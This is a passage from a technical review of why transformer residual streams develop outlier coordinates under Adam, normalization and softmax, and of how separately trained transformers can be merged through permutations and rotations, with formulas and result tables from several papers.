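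They often occur in the same coordinates, which makes them hard to separate. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *From Attention to Activation* that certain coordinates of GPT2-Medium were large at every position, whatever the input, and most extreme at the first. An average over all tokens can therefore hide what happens at the first one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the kurtosis of the residual stream, a measure of heavy tails, was 1,227 at the first token but 55 on average.

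### What kurtosis can and cannot detect

To compute the kurtosis of one token's activation vector, treat its d coordinates as a sample with mean μ and variance σ²:

kurtosis = (1/d) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

Elhage and colleagues proposed kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis. If the basis has no special role, each feature should point in a random direction. One can draw a random direction by filling a vector with independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling it, so each feature contributes roughly Gaussian values to the coordinates. The sum of these contributions is also roughly Gaussian, so its kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a Gaussian. Some papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

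For example, suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and we add 20 to one of them. The variance rises from 1 to about 1 + 20²/1,280 = 1.31. The fourth moment rises from 3 to about 130, almost entirely because of the term 20⁴/1,280 = 125. The kurtosis is therefore about 130/1.31², or 75. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, typically changing each by about 0.56, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. In the model Elhage and colleagues trained, the kurtosis also fell to almost exactly 3 when they viewed the activations in a random basis.

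Kurtosis also depends on width, so a wider model can have a higher kurtosis without being any more aligned with the axes. If one coordinate dominates completely, the kurtosis is close to the number of coordinates, d. Kaul and colleagues show that it is already about d − 4 when the outlier's size equals d, and the outliers in their models were larger than that. Their largest model has 2,048 coordinates and a mean first-token kurtosis of 1,657, so in most layers that token's vector must lie almost entirely along one axis.

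High kurtosis within single vectors is good evidence of alignment, but a value of 3 doesn't rule alignment out. If every coordinate held its own feature and the features had Gaussian values, the kurtosis would still be 3. The test also can't detect activations along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), one of the directions that Adam's symmetries allow training to favour. Adding the same number to every coordinate shifts the mean but not the deviations from it, so an activation of any size along this diagonal leaves the kurtosis unchanged.

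Measuring kurtosis separately for each token also matters, because pooling tokens whose vectors differ in length raises it in any basis. If half the tokens have Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1 and half with standard deviation 10, each token has a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled coordinates have a kurtosis of 5.9.

He and colleagues use a different quantity under the same name. They compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then divide the mean fourth power of these numbers by the square of their mean square. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and d when one dominates. If the outlier in the example with 1,280 coordinates appeared on every token, the result would be about 73 in the stored basis and 1.1 after a random rotation. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with the others in this section.

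### Training with rotations between the layers

Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates were outliers, and the number grew through the layers. When they replaced LayerNorm with a normalization with a single gain, the tails became, if anything, slightly heavier.

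Rotating the finished model had shown that rounding in the forward pass gave the stored axes no meaningful advantage, but rounding might still matter during training. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. In the shared-rotation model, every layer multiplied its output by the same rotation before adding it to the stream, and reversed that rotation when reading from the stream. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own rotation.

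Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, however, the vectors that the layers received after the rotation was reversed had tails about as heavy as the baseline's, so the outliers still appeared in the basis in which the weights are stored.

In exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation model is the baseline in different coordinates. If the baseline's stream holds z, this model's stream holds Rz, and each layer recovers z before using it. The weight gradients are also the same, so Adam takes the same steps. The two runs differ only in how the computer rounds the sums in the stream, and since the outliers still appeared, that rounding did not cause them.

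With independent rotations, Adam still singles out the stored axes of each matrix, but these axes correspond to different directions in the stream for different layers. Elhage and colleagues found only small tails in the inputs to the MLP blocks, mostly in early layers. They concluded that one layer has a small effect and that the large outliers arise when all layers use the same basis and reinforce each other.

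"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" names Adam as the suspected cause because it was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the basis, but the paper does not claim to have proved this. Rounding of the weight gradients is another possible cause, since it also happens in the stored basis and the shared rotation does not remove it.

Gradients are rounded in SGD too, so comparing it with Adam helps to separate these explanations. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on synthetic children's stories, reaches an excess kurtosis above 100. When the same model is trained by SGD with momentum, its excess kurtosis stays near 0 throughout, although it needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The difference in this model is therefore due to the optimizer, and the outliers are unnecessary for reaching that loss. However,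 the model and the stories are much simpler than a practical language model and its training data, and testing one architecture can't determine whether the choice of normalization or attention matters.

### OrthoAdam and softmax-1

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimizer as fast as Adam whose averages don't use the stored axes. Their OrthoAdam draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each of the model's parameter arrays at the start and keeps it fixed. With g as the gradient, each step is

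ḡ = Qg

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ḡ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

s = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

w ← w − ηQᵀs.

OrthoAdam rotates the gradient, applies Adam, and rotates the step back, as Maes and colleagues did in their speed tests. It still favours some axes, but these are random and differ between weight matrices, much as in the model with independent rotations.

Kaul and colleagues also changed the attention heads. In a trained transformer, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, even though it usually carries little information. Ordinary softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every position can see. A token that attracts attention in this way is an attention sink. The replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

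softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

If a head can attend to only one token, and that token's score is −5, ordinary softmax gives the token a weight of 1, while softmax-1 gives it 0.007. A head using softmax-1 can therefore attend to almost nothing.

The table shows Kaul and colleagues' ablation on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. All versions have learned position vectors and no biases in the linear layers. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. The last column gives how often the first token received the most attention, as a share of all queries across all heads.

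| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | ordinary | 26.9 | 263.7 | 30.8% |
| Adam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 244.7 | 2.2% |
| Adam | RMSNorm, separate gains | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 | 2.6% |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 2.0% |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 2.1% |
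| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 1.9% |
| SGD | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 2.2% |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 | 23.1% |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, separate gains | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 | 2.5% |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 | 2.3% |

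The strongest evidence that Adam causes outliers comes from the models with a single gain and softmax-1. Changing only the optimizer from Adam to OrthoAdam lowers their kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 and leaves perplexity almost the same. SGD has a similar effect on kurtosis. RMSProp scales each weight's step separately, as Adam does, but keeps no running average of the gradient itself. It still gives a kurtosis of 70.5, so the separate scaling is enough to produce outliers.

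The other models show that Adam is not the only cause. OrthoAdam lowers the kurtosis only from 245 to 188 in the model with LayerNorm, and raises the kurtosis from 230 to 381 in the model with separate gains in RMSNorm. Separate gains tie the training process to the stored coordinates even if the optimizer does not, because each gain multiplies one coordinate and passes its gradient back to that coordinate. Using a single gain doesn't remove the outliers if the model is still trained with Adam. Of the 11 versions in the table, only the one with OrthoAdam, a single gain and softmax-1 combines a kurtosis of about 3 with Adam's speed.

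The kurtosis of 323 for OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Ordinary softmax may require a very large vector at the first token, but it does not favour coordinate axes over other directions. A large vector in a random direction would have a kurtosis of about 3.

OrthoAdam may not fully remove the dependence on stored residual coordinates. As written, the algorithm treats each weight matrix as one long vector. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, Q would then have more than 5 trillion entries, far more than fit in the modest extra memory OrthoAdam used. For the matrices that write to the stream, Kaul and colleagues describe Q as having only as many rows as the stream has coordinates. If Q mixes only the output side of every matrix, Adam still computes its averages in the stored residual coordinates for the matrices that read from the stream. Rotating both sides of each matrix could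 test this conjecture.

### Whether outliers and attention sinks are related

Kaul and colleagues conclude that outliers and first-token attention are unrelated and have separate remedies. In the table of results from their longer training runs, each cell gives the kurtosis at the first token, followed by the mean kurtosis for all other tokens.

| Model | Neither change | Softmax-1 only | OrthoAdam only | Both |
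|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 314 / 78 | 106 / 81 | 261 / 11 | 7.6 / 7.0 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 515 / 142 | 175 / 144 | 446 / 20 | 10.1 / 7.3 |
| Llama2, 130M | 435 / 170 | 208 / 181 | 436 / 170 | 4.2 / 6.9 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 820 / 162 | – | – | 3.1 / 3.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 1,657 / 352 | – | – | 3.1 / 3.0 |

In the two smaller GPT-2 models, the claim is largely right for tokens after the first. Softmax-1 almost eliminates the attention sink but leaves the kurtosis at these later tokens unchanged, while OrthoAdam reduces it by 86%. At the first token, however, softmax-1 alone cuts the kurtosis by about two thirds, and OrthoAdam alone has little effect. These results suggest that most of the kurtosis of 323 in the ablation comes from the first token.

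The Llama2 model fits the claim less well. OrthoAdam alone has almost no effect there, even at later tokens, but adding it to softmax-1 lowers kurtosis at those tokens from 181 to 6.9. The two causes therefore interact in this architecture. When softmax-1 is not used, the largest activations at later tokens with and without OrthoAdam are 1,629 and 1,627. These are surprisingly close for separate training runs, so the comparison is worth repeating.

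Removing the outliers did not make the models worse at predicting text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 13.4 without the changes and 13.3 with both, while its largest first-token activation fell from 56,798 to 182. At this size and at 350 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes only in combination, so the results don't show how much each contributes in larger models.

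They also tested SGD only in combination with a single gain and softmax-1. Training with SGD and ordinary softmax, and separately with SGD and one gain per coordinate, would help explain the high values that remained under OrthoAdam. If the kurtosis stayed near 3 under SGD with ordinary softmax, for example, the kurtosis of 323 would probably come from something that OrthoAdam leaves in place.

### Removing normalization while keeping Adam

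He et al. studied how architecture affects outliers by training models of about 130 million parameters on computer code, using AdamW and several kinds of normalization. Outliers appeared with both RMSNorm and LayerNorm, whether LayerNorm came before each layer or after the addition to the stream. They were most severe in a model that used RMSNorm without learned gains, which agrees with Elhage et al.'s finding that unequal gains are not necessary for outliers.

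He and colleagues then removed the normalization layers. Their Outlier Protected block multiplies each layer's output by a small factor so that the stream doesn't grow too fast. It usually also normalizes queries and keys to keep attention from collapsing onto single tokens. Models built with it trained as well as standard models with LayerNorm, and at 1.2 billion parameters both had a perplexity of 13.9. By their measure, the new block's kurtosis never rose much above 20, while the standard model's was up to four orders of magnitude higher.

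These models still used AdamW, so Adam's dependence on the basis is not enough by itself to produce huge outliers. The new block also shrinks what each layer writes to the stream, so the experiment doesn't prove that normalization is the other necessary factor.

He and colleagues connect outliers to how similar the vectors of different tokens are. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. If K is their version of kurtosis, then

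n²d·K + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ_{a,b} (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ².

The right side adds up the squared dot products between tokens, including each token with itself. When many tokens have similar vectors, this total is large, so either the kurtosis or the sum over pairs of different coordinates must be large too. He and colleagues use this identity to explain why changes that keep the tokens' vectors distinct also tend to reduce outliers.

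But the right side is the same in every basis, so similarity between tokens can't explain why the outliers lie along coordinate axes. Suppose two tokens both have the vector (√2, 0). The right side is 16, K is 2, and the two terms on the left are 16 and 0. After a 45-degree counterclockwise rotation, both tokens have the vector (1, 1), K is 1, and the two terms on the left are 8 each. The tokens are just as similar as before, but part of that similarity now appears as a correlation between coordinates. The identity therefore helps explain the size of a shared vector, but the vector's alignment with a coordinate axis must come from something that depends on the basis.

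He and colleagues also found that large adaptive learning rates for individual weights favour outliers, and that the optimizer SOAP, which runs Adam in axes computed from the gradients, reduces them. In a 125-million-parameter model that combined SOAP with the Outlier Protected block, storing weights and activations in 8 bits raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 for the standard architecture trained with Adam.

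### Muon and the embedding

Park and colleagues tested whether outliers disappear under Muon, the rotation-equivariant optimizer for weight matrices. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. By default they trained the embedding and unembedding with Adam, as is usual.

They also tried two changes to the architecture, RMSNorm with a single gain and a pair of learned square matrices. One matrix comes after the embedding and the other before the unembedding, and both can be multiplied into the neighbouring matrices after training. The last column of the table gives perplexity after simple rounding of weights, activations and cached keys and values to 4 bits.

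| Training | Gains | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | separate | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | separate | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | separate | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon, also for embeddings | separate | no | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | single | no | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
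| Muon, Adam for embeddings | single | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Switching most matrices from Adam to Muon lowered the excess kurtosis by only 13%. Switching the embeddings too lowered it much further, so Adam can maintain large outliers even when it trains only the embeddings.

The symmetry argument accounts for the last row. In the other models, either the gains or Adam's updates to the embeddings tie training to the stored residual coordinates. In the last model, the gains are equal by design, and the extra matrices separate the embeddings from the stream. If we rotate the stream by R, the square matrix P after the embedding E can absorb the rotation by becoming RP, so E stays the same. The same works in reverse at the unembedding. Adam therefore takes the same steps on the embeddings with or without the rotation, while Muon's steps on the other matrices rotate with the stream. No stored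 residual coordinate has an advantage over a random direction, and the measured excess kurtosis was 0.04.

Park et al. never used Adam alone to train the single-gain model or the one with extra matrices, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of Muon in this final design. Kaul et al. and Elhage et al. both found high kurtosis with Adam and a single gain, so Adam would probably produce outliers here too, but the extra matrices make this less certain. The experiment also covers only one model size. Kurtosis is an imperfect guide to rounding errors. The model trained entirely with Muon had a fifth of the Adam model's excess kurtosis, but its 4-bit perplexity was ten times as high.

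Park and colleagues then trained the final design on a trillion tokens. Its kurtosis stayed low, and training took only 2% longer than with Adam. After 4-bit rounding, its perplexity was 45.9, compared with 14,476 for a model trained with Adam on the same amount of text. Applying QuaRot, which rotates a finished model before rounding, reduced the perplexities to 14.4 and 16.6, respectively. Most of the Adam model's increase in perplexity from rounding therefore came from the alignment of its large values with the stored axes, which a rotation can undo.

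The model without outliers used ordinary softmax and still had attention sinks. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of the heads with sinks had a few very large coordinates, and most tokens received strongly negative scores. In the model without outliers, the large values were spread over many coordinates and the scores were more balanced. This supports the view of Kaul and colleagues that a sink doesn't require outlier dimensions, but it also shows that outlier dimensions can be removed without softmax-1. Park and colleagues found no activations more than 6 standard deviations from the mean. That test would miss a long vector spread evenly over all coordinates, so the first token's vector may still have been unusually long.

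Adam also affects embeddings in a way that doesn't depend on the stored axes. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) study why a language model's embeddings drift together in one direction. When the model predicts a token, the gradients for all the token vectors in the unembedding add up to zero, so SGD leaves the mean of those vectors unchanged. Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare tokens, so its updates don't add up to zero and the mean moves.

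Averaging Adam's squared gradients over the whole vocabulary almost eliminated the drift. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean token vector fell from 82% to 3% of the average length of the token vectors. Step sizes that differed between tokens but not between coordinates would be enough to cause such a drift, and they would have the same effect under any rotation of the stream. Adam can therefore create a large shared vector and align vectors with the coordinates through separate mechanisms.

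### How a coordinate might keep growing

These experiments identify conditions under which outliers appear, but they don't explain step by step how a coordinate becomes so large. Kaul and colleagues looked for an explanation in Adam's running averages of squared gradients. In a GPT-2 model trained with Adam, these averages were unusually small for the residual coordinates with unusually large weights in the MLP output matrices. Adam divides its updates by the square root of these averages, so they argue that small values cause disproportionately large steps, especially early in training. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the averages were much more uniform.

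The small squared gradients could also be a result of the outlier instead of its cause, because normalization makes the gradient of a large coordinate small. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so the gradient with respect to the vector must be perpendicular to it. If the stream is (10, 1), the gradient must be a multiple of (−1, 10), so the large coordinate's gradient is a tenth the size of the other's.

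Both effects could operate together. In this example, gradient descent would move the large coordinate a tenth as fast as the small one, but Adam's scaling would let both move at similar speeds. Normalization would slow changes to a coordinate once it had become large, and Adam would remove this slowdown. This would fit the finding that outliers stay small when either Adam or the normalization layers are absent. Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training* likewise suggests that outliers come from an interaction between Adam's scaling and normalization. The argument doesn't explain why the coordinate should move further from zero instead of back towards it, and none of these experiments tests the argument directly.

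The outliers that researchers find also depend on where they measure. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains in normalization layers add further outlier coordinates. These outliers appear in the vector that a layer receives after the gains have multiplied it, and may not be present in the residual stream itself.

### Muon in recent models

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a variant of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In the ablation by Park and colleagues, the usual pairing of Muon with Adam for embeddings left the excess kurtosis at 1,575 when the gains were separate, so a model trained with Muon may still have outlier dimensions.

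*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon with Adam in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Across eight benchmarks, the models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than the Adam models on four, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and nearly the same on the other two. They also lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization on six of the eight. Any outliers have already formed before fine-tuning starts, so these small differences are weak evidence about how Muon affects their formation.

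## Matching each part of a transformer under its own symmetry

A network can compute |x| with two ReLU neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The neurons have input weights 1 and −1, and both have output weight 1. A copy with the neurons swapped has input weights −1 and 1 and computes the same function. But if we average the weights of the two networks, both input weights become 0, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the copy's neurons back before averaging avoids this.

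Separately trained transformers pose this problem in every layer. To merge two of them, one keeps network A fixed and applies function-preserving symmetries to network B until its weights are as close as possible to A's. The usual measure of success is the loss barrier. With θ_A and θ_B as the weights after alignment and L as the loss, it is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)].

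A barrier near zero means every mixture of the two networks works about as well as the networks themselves. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permuting hidden neurons would be enough to achieve this for networks trained with SGD. Permutations work for a transformer's hidden neurons, but the residual stream and the attention heads have larger symmetries and need other methods.

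### Pairing hidden neurons by assignment

Suppose we have a score for how similar each neuron of A is to each neuron of B. The linear assignment problem is to pair the neurons one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. Greedily taking the best pair first can miss the highest total. If neuron 1 of A scores 0.9 and 0.8 with the two neurons of B, and neuron 2 scores 0.8 and 0.1, the greedy pairing totals 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the other totals 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

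The scores can come from activations or weights. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and correlates their neurons' activations. Weight matching needs no data and scores a pair of neurons by adding the dot product of their reading weights to that of their writing weights. Reordering neurons does not change the length of any weight vector, so the pairing with the highest total score also minimizes the squared distance between the two sets of weights.

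In a plain chain of layers, a neuron's input weights follow the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so the best pairing in one layer depends on the pairings in neighbouring layers. Finding the best pairings for all layers together is NP-hard, and no efficient exact method is known. Git Re-Basin (Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues, 2022) therefore pairs neurons one layer at a time and repeats. Verma and Elbayad note in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) that it brought the loss barrier to zero for widened ResNets.

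A transformer's MLP blocks connect to the rest of the model only through the residual stream, so we can compare the MLP weights of two transformers only after expressing both residual streams in the same coordinates.

### Rotating one stream onto the other

Let X_A and X_B be two matrices whose corresponding columns should match. The columns could be the stream vectors of the two networks on the same tokens, or weight vectors that read from or write to the stream. Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes ‖X_A − OX_B‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Since O preserves lengths,

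‖X_A − OX_B‖² = ‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2⟨O, M⟩, with M = X_A X_Bᵀ,

where ⟨O, M⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of O and M and adds the products. Only this last term depends on O, so we need to make it as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ that are never negative. Substituting this gives

⟨O, M⟩ = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = UᵀOV.

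Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when every zᵢᵢ is 1, which makes Z the identity and gives the solution O = UVᵀ.

For example, let the columns of X_B be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the columns of X_A be the same vectors rotated 45 degrees clockwise, (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). M is already a rotation, so O equals M and the match is exact. The best permutation keeps both coordinates in place and leaves a squared distance of 1.17.

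Permutations match rotations much less well in a wide stream. To measure how close a rotation is to a signed permutation, Sweeney pairs each old coordinate with a new one, choosing the pairing that maximizes the sum of the absolute values of the corresponding matrix entries, and then averages those values. This average is 1 for a signed permutation and 0.71 for the 45-degree turn. For a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates it is at most about 0.06, because the length of each row is spread over thousands of entries.

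After folding the centring and the gains, Theus and colleagues compute one O for the whole model from the weights along the residual path. Pairing the neurons requires O, and computing O requires knowing which weight vectors belong together, so the method alternates between the two steps. On small vision transformers, the barrier fell steadily and levelled off after five rounds. When they used a permutation of the stream instead of O, repeating the steps brought no significant improvement.

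### Pairing and merging attention heads

Theus and colleagues compare heads using the products that determine what each head computes. Comparing query matrices alone would be misleading because a head's queries and keys can change basis together without affecting its scores. After rotating B's stream, they add the squared distance between two heads' query-key products to the squared distance between their value-output products. They calculate this sum for every pair of heads, then use linear assignment to find the pairing with the smallest total.

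Even correctly paired heads can't always be averaged matrix by matrix. Maurya and colleagues give the example of two identical heads, except that one has its query matrix multiplied by c and its key matrix divided by c. If we average the query matrices and the key matrices separately, the merged scores are the original ones times

(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4.

For c = 4, merging increases the scores by 56%, although both original heads had the same scores. For c = −1, the merged scores are all zero, so the merged head attends equally to every token.

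One remedy is to rotate one head into the other's internal basis before averaging. Zhang and colleagues use the Procrustes rotation R that minimizes the distance from one head's RW_Q and RW_K to the other head's query and key matrices, W_Q′ and W_K′. The solution is again UVᵀ, now from the singular value decomposition of W_Q′W_Qᵀ + W_K′W_Kᵀ. They find a second rotation for the value and output matrices in the same way. With RoPE, the query-key rotation would have to stay within each frequency pair.

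Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a pretrained language model on different datasets and averaged pairs of them. The rotations brought the weights of two models closer together than permutation-based methods did, but merging improved little. For RoBERTa, matching before plain averaging did not change the scores for classifying emotions or finding names in text. For the larger DeBERTa, it raised the score for finding names from 27.5 to 31.3, and from 10.8 to 23.3 on text from a different source, but the emotion score stayed at 3.0. Copies of one pretrained model start with the same internal bases, which may be why there was often little to correct.

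For two vision transformers, matching raised the averaged model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With a stronger merging method, matching raised accuracy from 32.1% to 32.5%. These experiments rotated only the attention weights, paired each head with the head of the same index, and did not rotate the residual stream. If the two models' streams used different bases, no rotation inside the heads could have corrected the mismatch.

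Maurya and colleagues avoid choosing an internal basis by merging the products of the query and key matrices, then factoring the result into new query and key matrices. Each product has rank at most the head's width, but the average of two products can have rank up to twice that width. When the rank exceeds the head's width, the merge requires either discarding the smallest singular values or widening the merged head, which makes the model slower.

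### Permuting the stream of BERT

Verma and Elbayad tried permutations in every part of the transformer, including the residual stream. They merged all ten pairs of five MultiBERTs, which are BERT models trained from different random starting points and with different data orders. To find the permutations, they correlated activations on 100,000 sentences from books. In the attention layers, they first found the best pairing of coordinates for each pair of heads, then used the resulting total correlations to pair the heads. The table gives the loss barriers for predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text. To compute these barriers, Verma and Elbayad subtract the plain average of the two original networks' losses, which differs little from the definition above when the networks are equally good.

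| Parts merged | How they were matched | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| MLP and attention | neurons only, attention averaged as stored | 4.31 |
| MLP and attention | neurons, and coordinates within heads of the same index | 4.13 |
| MLP and attention | neurons, and coordinates across all heads | 3.97 |
| MLP and attention | neurons, heads, and coordinates within heads | 3.71 |
| Stream only | no permutation | 4.95 |
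| Stream only | one permutation, from activations after the embedding | 7.58 |
| Stream only | one permutation, from activations after the last layer | 7.41 |
| Stream only | one permutation, from activations of all layers | 7.34 |
| Stream only | a separate permutation at each residual connection | 9.38 |

The matching that respected the head structure gave the lowest barrier in the first group. Matching coordinates across all heads breaks the model's function because it mixes heads that compute separate attention patterns. Even after the best matching, the average correlation between paired neurons or head coordinates was at most 0.3.

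In the residual stream, every fitted permutation was worse than no permutation. Verma and Elbayad attribute this to the residual connections, which require the same permutation in every layer and so leave little freedom to find a good one. Using a separate permutation at each connection adds freedom but isn't a symmetry, and it produced the highest barrier.

A cautious reading of these results is that the matching method found no permutation that brought the two streams into agreement. They are not evidence that a rotation would have worked. In BERT, unequal gains rule out most rotations, so permutations are close to the full set of exact symmetries. Oddly, leaving the coordinates in their stored order worked better than matching them. The method standardizes each coordinate before correlating, so it ignores differences in size and could easily pair a very large coordinate with a small one.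 A comparison with a random permutation would have shown whether the stored order already carried some information.

The result was also different when Verma and Elbayad fine-tuned the same models on eight language-understanding tasks. Permuting the stream then lowered the barrier slightly compared with matching only neurons and heads. Matching all three gave a lower barrier than plain averaging on six of the eight tasks. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the barrier fell from 2.74 to 1.93.

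### Replacing the permutation by a rotation

Theus and colleagues compared permutations and rotations of the stream. They trained vision transformers with six layers and a stream of 256 coordinates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also trained two small GPT-2 models on books, each with six layers and a stream of 512 coordinates. The table gives the barriers on test data.

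| Method | Stream matched by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | nothing | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | permutation | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching | permutation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in the kind of transformation allowed on the residual stream. Rotations removed the barrier completely for the vision transformers and cut it by about three quarters for GPT-2. Weight matching with a rotation, which uses no data, did about as well as learned matching with a permutation on GPT-2 and slightly better on CIFAR-10.

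Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and treats the permutations and the rotation as parameters to train. At each step it transforms B, mixes the two networks with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes the mixture's ordinary training loss on a batch of labelled data. Adam adjusts the transformations to lower this loss. After each adjustment, the method replaces the trained matrices with the nearest permutations and rotation, so B still computes its original function. Learned matching took 5 passes through the images, while training the networks took 150. For GPT-2, it took a quarter of a pass, while training took 5.

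Part of the advantage of rotations could come from easier training. Rotations can change gradually, but permutations change in discrete steps, so the method has to use an approximate gradient for them. But permutations of the stream also failed to improve under repeated weight matching, which uses no gradients.

When learning did not start from weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the images. Theus and colleagues compared the transformations before and after learning and found that the pairings of neurons and heads had hardly changed. The improvement came mostly from rotating the residual stream further, largely by angles below 45 degrees.

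Rotations also made it possible to connect vision transformers of different widths, 256 and 512 coordinates, by placing the narrow stream inside the wide one. Along the line between them, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model but not over a stretch near the larger one.

### What a barrier of zero means

The zero barrier in the table shows that B can be changed, without altering its function, so that the straight line between it and A has low loss. The barriers were measured on test data, so the learned transformations didn't merely memorize the images used to fit them. A rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 free parameters, and learned matching sets them to make the mixture classify well, without requiring the two networks' activations to agree. The zero therefore doesn't measure how similar the networks are or show that each direction in one stream has a unique counterpart in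 the other.

Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which can match one neuron partly to several others. These often lowered the loss of the mixture halfway between the networks, but the transformed B generally no longer computed its original function, so a low loss there is weaker evidence about the original networks.

Networks can even merge well because their units do *not* match. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for permutations that keep two networks from interfering with each other. For the activations a and the next layer's weights W of the two networks, the goal is

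W_A a_B = 0 and W_B a_A = 0

in every hidden layer. The averaged network then carries both computations side by side.

Suppose networks A and B each compute ReLU(x) with one neuron and have a second neuron whose weights are all 0. Ordinary matching pairs the two active neurons, so the averaged network is the same as A and B. If we instead pair each active neuron with the other network's unused one, all reading and writing weights in the average are 0.5, and its output is 0.5 · ReLU(0.5x) + 0.5 · ReLU(0.5x), or half of ReLU(x). This output is correct up to a factor of 2, even though the active neurons were not paired with each other.

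In a deeper network, the output shrinks further with each layer. Shrinking all logits by the same factor leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the predictions less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the logits before computing the barrier.

Finding such permutations is harder than linear assignment, because whether two neurons interfere depends on where all the others go. Ito and colleagues solve the problem approximately, using either activations or weights alone. They tested the method on VGG-11, an image classifier, at its standard width, trained twice on CIFAR-10. The two networks had an average accuracy of 86.7%. Simply averaging their weights gave 60.9%, weight matching gave 80.4%, and the new method gave 87.1% using only the weights.

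Ito and colleagues also used the method to merge networks trained on different tasks. They trained one ResNet-20, 16 times as wide as usual, on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, with both using the same five outputs. After permuting the neurons, they added the two networks' weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking. The merged network was 83.3% accurate on the combined test images, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two networks' logits. Weight matching did worse here than merging without permutation. Networks trained on different classes probably share fewer units, so pairing similar units helps less.

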